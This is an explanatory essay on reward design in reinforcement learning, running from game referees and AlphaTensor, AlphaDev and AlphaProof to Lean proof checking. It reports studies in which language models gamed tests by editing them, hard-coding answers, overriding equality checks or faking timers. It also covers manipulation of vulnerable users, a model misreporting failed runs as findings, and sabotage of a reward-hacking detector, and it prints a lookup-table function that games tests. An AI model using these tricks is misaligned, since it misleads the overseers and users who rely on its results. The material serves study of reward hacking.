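Asking this before training is worthwhile even when the answer is a long list. Osei's cleaning robot, which put rugs over dirt, could raise its proxy reward without cleaning in two ways. It could cover the dirt or pick it up and never take it to the bin. Osei charged the robot a cost of 1 for each, and proved that in this small world

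$$\text{gain in proxy reward}=\text{dirt put in the bin}+\text{total cost}.$$

The original robot raised its proxy reward by 2, entirely by covering dirt. After training with the penalties, the robot gained 3, of which 2 came from dirt it had put in the bin and 1 from dirt it was still carrying at the end. It never used a rug. Its training also required recorded demonstrations of actual cleaning, because covering dirt takes one action, while cleaning takes a long sequence that an untrained robot rarely completes by chance.

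Both robots finished with a score of 23 on the dirt sensor, so nobody could have told them apart from the reward alone. Osei's equation holds because the designer could list every way to make dirt disappear from a grid of 25 cells, but there are more ways in a real house, such as hiding dirt in a cupboard.

### Rewards from approval and engagement

Companies can measure whether users liked an answer or kept reading, and they can collect millions of these results, so noise and delay are small problems. However, the learner is rewarded for influencing the same users whose reactions are being measured.

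In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. The models competed to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. Training improved the results that it rewarded, but it also changed the models' behaviour in other ways:

| Setting | Increase in the rewarded result | Other increases |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
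| Elections | 4.9% in share of the vote | 22.3% in disinformation, 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation, 16.3% in promoting harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The percentages are relative to the models' behavior before this training, so a large increase can start from a low baseline. Real people may also be harder to fool than simulated ones. Still, a company that measured only engagement would have seen a modest improvement and no sign of a problem.

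An average can hide gaming that affects only a few users. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everybody else properly. At that rate, a company that checked 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. It would need to check about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

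Whether any of this counts as reward hacking depends on the designer's goal. If a shopkeeper wants only sales, the reward matches the goal, even if the goal is unpleasant. A shopkeeper who wants customers to buy things that suit them would have to measure that too, perhaps by asking them a month later, which would again delay the reward.

### Work that somebody has to grade by hand

For some tasks, no program can compute the result even after a long wait. Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI progress, faced this problem when it tested whether AI models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and writing short research reports. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account,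 and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

Epoch judged the work against a *rubric*, a list of things it would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

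A program would have struggled to do the grading, as one example shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report had data and a conclusion, and a grader would have had to understand the experiment to see that the conclusion was wrong.

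In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models whose work Epoch had graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so the index did not reflect the 17-point difference in the quality of their work. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

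A reward of 1 for work that meets the employee standard and 0 for anything else would work poorly here, because every attempt would have scored 0. Rewarding the percentage of requirements met would give a learner something to improve, but that percentage is only a proxy for the quality of the work. On a rubric with 20 equally weighted items, a report can score 95 per cent while failing the item on whether its conclusion follows from the data.

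Hand grading is also slow. If grading one report takes an hour, distinguishing a model version that scores 50 per cent from one that scores 51 per cent takes 78,400 hours, or about 39 years of full-time work for one person.

Using another model as the grader can introduce bias. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, so a model trained on its own grades would be rewarded for keeping its faults. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an automated reviewer on papers written by AI agents and concluded that the reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A review that also examined the material behind the papers found three kinds of failure.

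Writing down the requirements helps a model do the work. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (Deng, 2026) presents a system that writes a rubric for a research task before starting it, using the instructions, the data and earlier literature. The agent then checks its report against the rubric and revises the report. This raised scores by an average of 2 to 3 points on one benchmark and 16.8 points on 20 tasks from another. Using such a rubric as a training reward would be riskier, because the agent would gain nothing from meeting a requirement the rubric left out.

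Parts of a job may become measurable before the whole job does. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A person can tell at a glance whether a basic chart is acceptable, but judging a research plan may require carrying it out.

### Six tasks compared

The table below applies the five checks for games and the four tests for real-world outcomes. In the table, the NetHack reward is 1 for ascending and 0 for anything else. The backgammon reward is for winning the match, and the sepsis reward is for survival at 90 days.

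Dice add noise to backgammon, but a program can play enough games to average it out. A sepsis program can't fake a patient's survival, but it can get a high estimated score by exploiting misleading records. Survival also doesn't measure how well the patient recovers. For a driving program, arrival can be measured quickly, but measuring how often it causes a serious crash may take years of driving.

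| Check | Chess | Backgammon | NetHack | Driving | Sepsis treatment | Research reports | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the result the goal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Fidelity: the learner neglects whatever the result leaves out |
| Is the simulator exact and cheap? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Fidelity if it is inexact, learnability if it is slow |
| Does every ending have one value? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Fidelity: the reward depends on who scores the ending |
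| Are the moves closed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fidelity: the learner can succeed by doing something outside the task |
| Can the learner improve from results alone? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Learnability: nearly every attempt gets the same reward, or there are too few attempts |
| Is there little noise? | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Learnability: each improvement takes more trials to detect |
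| Does the result arrive quickly? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Learnability, and fidelity too if the designer switches to a faster proxy |
| Is the measurement hard to fool? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Fidelity: training favours whatever produces false successes |
| Can a program measure everything that matters? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Fidelity: the designer has to reward a proxy or pay people to grade |

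## Giving proofs, algorithms and code a referee like a game's

The rules of chess determine who has won. For most other tasks, an engineer who wants such a referee has to build one, often by turning the task into a one-player game. The engineer chooses a state a program can store, a set of moves, an ending the program can recognise and a calculation that grades the ending. DeepMind has done this for matrix multiplication, sorting and mathematical proof, each time with a learner modelled on AlphaZero. The grading is usually the hard part, because the calculation has to determine whether the job was done.

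### Multiplication as a board to clear

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of ordinary numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) looked for more such savings in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Their program, AlphaTensor, searches for them by playing a game they call TensorGame.

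The same kind of game works for multiplying two complex numbers, which makes a shorter example:

$$(a+bi)(c+di)=(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)\,i.$$

The obvious way to do this takes four multiplications. The starting board records how often each product appears in the two parts of the answer. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and which parts of the answer to add it to or subtract it from, and the program removes that contribution from the board. The goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

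| | Real part: ac, ad, bc, bd | Imaginary part: ac, ad, bc, bd |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Add (a+b)c to both parts | 0, 0, −1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Add a(d−c) to the imaginary part | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Subtract b(c+d) from the real part | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The player has cleared the board in three moves, so three multiplications are enough. The real part is (a+b)c − b(c+d), and the imaginary part is (a+b)c + a(d−c). The contributions add up exactly to the starting board, so the formulas are correct for all numbers and don't need to be tested on examples. AlphaTensor's moves use only coefficients from a small fixed set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so rounding can't make a board look clear when it isn't.

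The player loses 1 point per move. Although this is a reward for steps, the total depends only on the finished algorithm, because each move is one of its multiplications. If the player reaches the move limit before clearing everything, it also loses an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear what is left. For example, if the limit is 10 and 4 more moves would certainly clear the remainder, the total is −14. Some correct algorithm scores at least that well, so an unfinished game can never score higher than the best correct algorithm.

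This reward is perfect for a designer who wants the fewest multiplications, but an algorithm with fewer multiplications isn't necessarily faster on a given chip. When Fawzi and colleagues wanted fast algorithms, they used measured running time as the reward.

The hardest of the five checks was whether AlphaTensor could learn at all. Most interesting boards have more than a trillion possible moves, and there is no equally weak opponent to beat. Fawzi and colleagues therefore made practice boards by adding up random moves, so that each board had a known solution. Training on both the practice boards and the real ones worked much better than training on either alone.

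AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen's method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in that arithmetic for 50 years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 multiplications to 76.

### Sorting programs that have to be right and fast

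AlphaDev built programs from basic processor instructions, adding one per move. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) rewarded it for correct outputs and for speed. They checked correctness by running the programs on test inputs.

Tests can be as good as a proof when they cover every case. If a program only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their order, so 13 tests cover every possible ordering of three numbers, including ties. But Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev on VarInt, a routine for reading compactly stored numbers, and tested it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. The reward for speed probably discouraged storing the 80 answers in a table, but a program that saved time by mishandling a rare input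 not among the 80 would still have passed.

A program's running time is also a noisier measure than a game's result. Other work on the same machine can slow a program down but rarely speeds it up, so Mankowitz and colleagues took 1,000 measurements and used the fifth percentile, meaning only one run in twenty was faster. Counting instructions was a good proxy for speed only when programs had no branches, because a shorter program with branches was not reliably faster. AlphaDev learned to predict running times, so the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs it generated.

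One of AlphaDev's discoveries removes an instruction from a standard sorting routine. Where the standard routine takes the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, AlphaDev's version compares only A and B. The result is the same because an earlier step guarantees that B is no larger than C. A reviewer might have taken the missing comparison for a mistake and put it back, but the tests showed that it was unnecessary. Mankowitz and colleagues rewrote the new routines in C++, and the maintainers of a widely used sorting library adopted them after a review.

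### Learning to prove theorems

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A user builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small program called the *kernel* checks the whole proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned proof-writing in Lean into a game for a program called AlphaProof. The state is what AlphaProof may assume and what it still has to prove, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when Lean accepts a proof or the computing budget runs out.

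AlphaProof loses 1 point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the problem into separate parts, only the longest part counts. For example, if two parts need ten tactics in total, a split of 3 and 7 scores −7, while a split of 5 and 5 scores −5. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly. The penalty can't turn a failure into a success, because the network trains only on proofs that Lean accepts.

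Every game of chess can start from the same position, but a prover needs many different theorems, and people had written too few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. In tests on 50 olympiad problems, only 60 per cent of the translations were correct, and in combinatorics only a third were.

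These errors did little harm in training. A bad translation is still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each one. Lean checked either kind of attempt correctly, even if the statement differed from the original problem.

A program called the matchmaker chose which statements to try. It favoured new statements and those AlphaProof sometimes solved over those it always or never solved. This kept the difficulty close to AlphaProof's level, as an equal opponent does in self-play. For an especially hard problem, a language model also wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trained on these before it solved the original.

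| Computing per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam (undergraduate) problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two or three days on variants of each one. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslated problem would still have been useful practice in earlier training, but here it would have led to a correct proof of a different statement from the one in the contest.

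By late 2026 the same kind of referee was checking some of the hardest results in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a series of checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows one independent checker accepting the full proof in under 28 minutes.

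That settles whether the hypothesis is true, but someone who wanted to know why it is true has more work to do. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that Alpöge released only the code and a four-page note, not a paper. A reward for proofs that Lean accepts would be a perfect specification for finding out whether the hypothesis is true, but it would leave out most of what a reader needs to understand why.

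### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. A person still has to decide whether that is the theorem they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, written to say that for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and any $n$ of at least 3,

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Nobody could prove it, so a learner rewarded for proofs would get nothing for trying.

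A translation error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the translator writes "or" instead of "and", so that only one of the two numbers has to be prime. Then $n=2+(n-2)$ always works, and a learner can collect its reward with a one-line proof. The checker is right to accept the proof, but the reward no longer matches the goal. A system rewarded for proving statements it wrote itself would have an incentive to make such errors.

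The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis nearly went wrong in this way. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had to use a construction that supplies one. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude this point, and two mathematicians noticed. If the supplied value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but the current version excludes the point anyway.

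People could examine that statement closely because it is short and belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts review. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. They also checked an exported copy of the proof, which no malicious code in the original could affect. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, because a proof with added axioms could assume what it was supposed to prove.

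Other statements take far more reading to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. According to Xena, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and no one seemed to have checked them all. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check might assume so.

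A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had written out its results fully in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, show that the Lean proof doesn't follow the argument in the written proof. This isn't an objection to the Lean proof, which has to be valid only for the statement it proves, but it is a good reason not to treat the written argument as checked.

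The checker is software too, so it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of a well-known conjecture that passed Lean's official kernel in July 2026 because of a programming error, which Lean's developers fixed within days. Lean now comes with several additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) of not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Rewarding a learner for accepted proofs would still give it a reason to look for such bugs.

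### What tests can settle about code

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so engineers usually judge it with tests. A developer training a language model to write code can give a reward of 1 if the code passes them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and there are five fixed tests. This function passes every one:

```
answers = {
    ():        [],
    (1,):      [1],
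    (5, 4):    [4, 5],
    (3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
    (2, 2, 1): [1, 2, 2],
}

def sort(numbers):
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), numbers)
```

One function looks the list up in a table of answers and returns any other list unchanged. Another actually sorts the list but drops repeated numbers, so it fails the last test and earns 0, though it is much closer to what the developer wanted. Partial credit would raise its reward to 0.8, still less than the lookup table's 1.

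Random tests would quickly expose the table. Here is what to expect from 100 random lists of five numbers:

| | Five fixed tests | All five numbers different | Numbers from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 5 passed | About 1 passed | About 5 passed |
| Drops repeated numbers | 4 passed | 100 passed | 0 passed |
| Correct sort | 5 passed | 100 passed | 100 passed |

The table passes only when a random list happens to be in order already. The other function's bug appears only when a list contains a repeated number. Five numbers between 1 and 4 must include a repeat, so they reveal the bug every time. If the developer drew the five numbers from 1 to a million, only about one list in 100,000 would contain a repeat, and 100 tests would almost certainly miss the bug. Random tests catch memorised answers, but somebody still has to think about which inputs the code might get wrong.

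The program also has to check the output for a list it has just generated. For sorting, it can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If it checked only the order, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A request to make a website's checkout page less confusing has no such check.

Hiding the tests also helps, because a model that sees the description but not the five tests can't write the table. The submitted function might still find the tests while it runs, so the developer has to run it where it can't read them or change the scoring program. If the learner attempts the same task thousands of times, it can gradually learn from the rewards what the hidden tests accept, so new tests for each attempt are safer than a fixed secret list.

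### How often models pass without doing the work

Cheating is hard to count when an honest solution can also pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They changed tests from two coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the models to follow the written task and not to edit the tests, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

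When tasks had one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of those from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large, real programs, and 2.9 per cent of the single-function problems from LiveCodeBench. These rates are for models from 2025, and they differ so much that quoting a single rate of cheating for any model would be misleading.

Some models edited the tests, even though the task explicitly forbade it. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or counted how often the test had called their function and changed the answer accordingly. Another trick was to return an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with. The task did not explicitly forbid these other methods.

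Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on tasks with contradictory tests |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, telling the model to stop if the tests were wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench |
| A way to flag the task for a person and stop | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on SWE-bench, and o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Up to 10 attempts, with feedback | Average across models rose from 33% to 38% on SWE-bench |

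The strictest instructions lowered o3's cheating rate only to 33 per cent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, partly because a model that can't see an absurd answer will rarely give it, but it also reduced success on the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but left the other tricks available.

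In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar contrast in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1 per cent of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 may have done so more often on the first set because it could see the full scoring code. Zhong and colleagues mention that in one of those tests a model replaced the function that measured time so that its program appeared faster.

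Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that writing code just to satisfy the tests had fallen by 67 per cent in Claude Opus 4 and 69 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. ImpossibleBench, which is separate from Anthropic's own evaluations, also found less cheating in the newer Claude models, but Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

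A model that learns to cheat on tests may behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of runs.

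Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depended on what the model had learned about its own conduct, as well as on the tricks themselves. The researchers had supplied the documents and picked tasks with known weaknesses, so the 12 per cent isn't an estimate for ordinary training. But the result does mean that developers can't assume faulty code is the worst outcome of a faulty test.

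### Self-play with a borrowed referee

Language models can make up their own tasks, as AlphaZero in effect made up its own opponents, but they still need something outside the model to decide whether an answer is right. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a single model propose short Python programs and then solve puzzles about them, such as predicting the output or finding an input that would produce a given output. They checked its answers by running the code.

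The proposer's reward was 0 if the solver always or never got the puzzle right, and 1 minus the solver's success rate otherwise. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight gave a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven out of eight gave 0.125. The proposer therefore gained most from puzzles that the solver rarely solved. AlphaProof's matchmaker also selected for mixed results, but it chose from existing statements. In both cases the model could influence which questions came up but not which answers were right.

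That protects the solver's reward better than it protects the designer's wider goal. If the designer wants a model that reasons well about everyday problems, success at Python puzzles is a proxy. Zhao and colleagues found gains on standard mathematics and coding tests without using any human-written problems in this stage, but they started from a model already trained on a great deal of human text.

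*SPIRAL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), used the rules of actual games as its referee. A language model played tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, and was rewarded only for the results. Training on the poker game alone improved its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. The rules guaranteed only that the reward was perfect for winning at poker, so the researchers had to measure mathematical performance separately.

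### How far outcome rewards can reach

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that is good at getting food has to see, remember where it buried nuts, and cope with the seasons and other squirrels. Those abilities don't need separate rewards. AlphaZero is a smaller example, since it learned openings and sacrifices from game results alone.

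Silver and Sutton took this further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that learning only from human judgements limits a system to ideas that people already recognise as good, whereas rewards based on measured consequences can favour ideas that nobody would have approved. Outcome rewards gave AlphaGo the same advantage with Move 37. Many outcomes can be measured, such as exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. For a user who wants to get fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user seems.

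One reply is mathematical. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, showed that some tasks can't be written as a sum of rewards for individual actions. Imagine a robot that passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but must not mix them. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the rewards for turning left, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ those for turning right. If the two permitted routes are equally good, with a total of $M$, then

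$$(L_1+R_2)+(R_1+L_2)=(L_1+L_2)+(R_1+R_2)=2M.$$

The two forbidden routes also average $M$, so at least one of them scores as well as the permitted ones. A designer can fix this by adding the first turn to the state and rewarding the result after the second turn. A chess program has to remember past positions for much the same reason. The example shows that leaving information out of the state can cause problems, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards are too weak for the task.

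The more serious objection is that people often can't write down what they want, even when the state records everything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this case against Silver and Sutton in 2025. If a system earns reward when people seem satisfied, it can also earn reward by deceiving or pressuring them, and a more capable system will be better at both. Adding heart rates and exam results gives the system more numbers to influence, but none of them defines the user's wellbeing the way the rules of chess define checkmate as a win.

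Silver and Sutton had partly anticipated this. In their proposal, the reward can change as people react, so a system told to make paperclips would get a different reward once its production began to worry them. They acknowledged that this wouldn't guarantee alignment. It is a reasonable answer for an assistant whose mistakes are visible and easy to undo, and it is roughly how companies already correct their products. It is much weaker in the cases that worried Byrnes, where the system can hide the problem or influence the people who are supposed to object.

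Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: what a learner could achieve with a suitable reward, and how to find such a reward. *Reward is Enough* mostly addresses the first and leaves the second open. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof are good evidence for its claim about what a learner could achieve, but their results were checked in ways that didn't depend on anyone's approval, so they are poor evidence that a user's satisfaction can replace such checks. *AI Finds A Way* takes a middle position, arguing that reward-driven search can speed up science if researchers combine well-defined objectives with rigorous checking and their own judgement. A system could then suggest a surprising experiment, provided that somebody runs the experiment before rewarding the suggestion.
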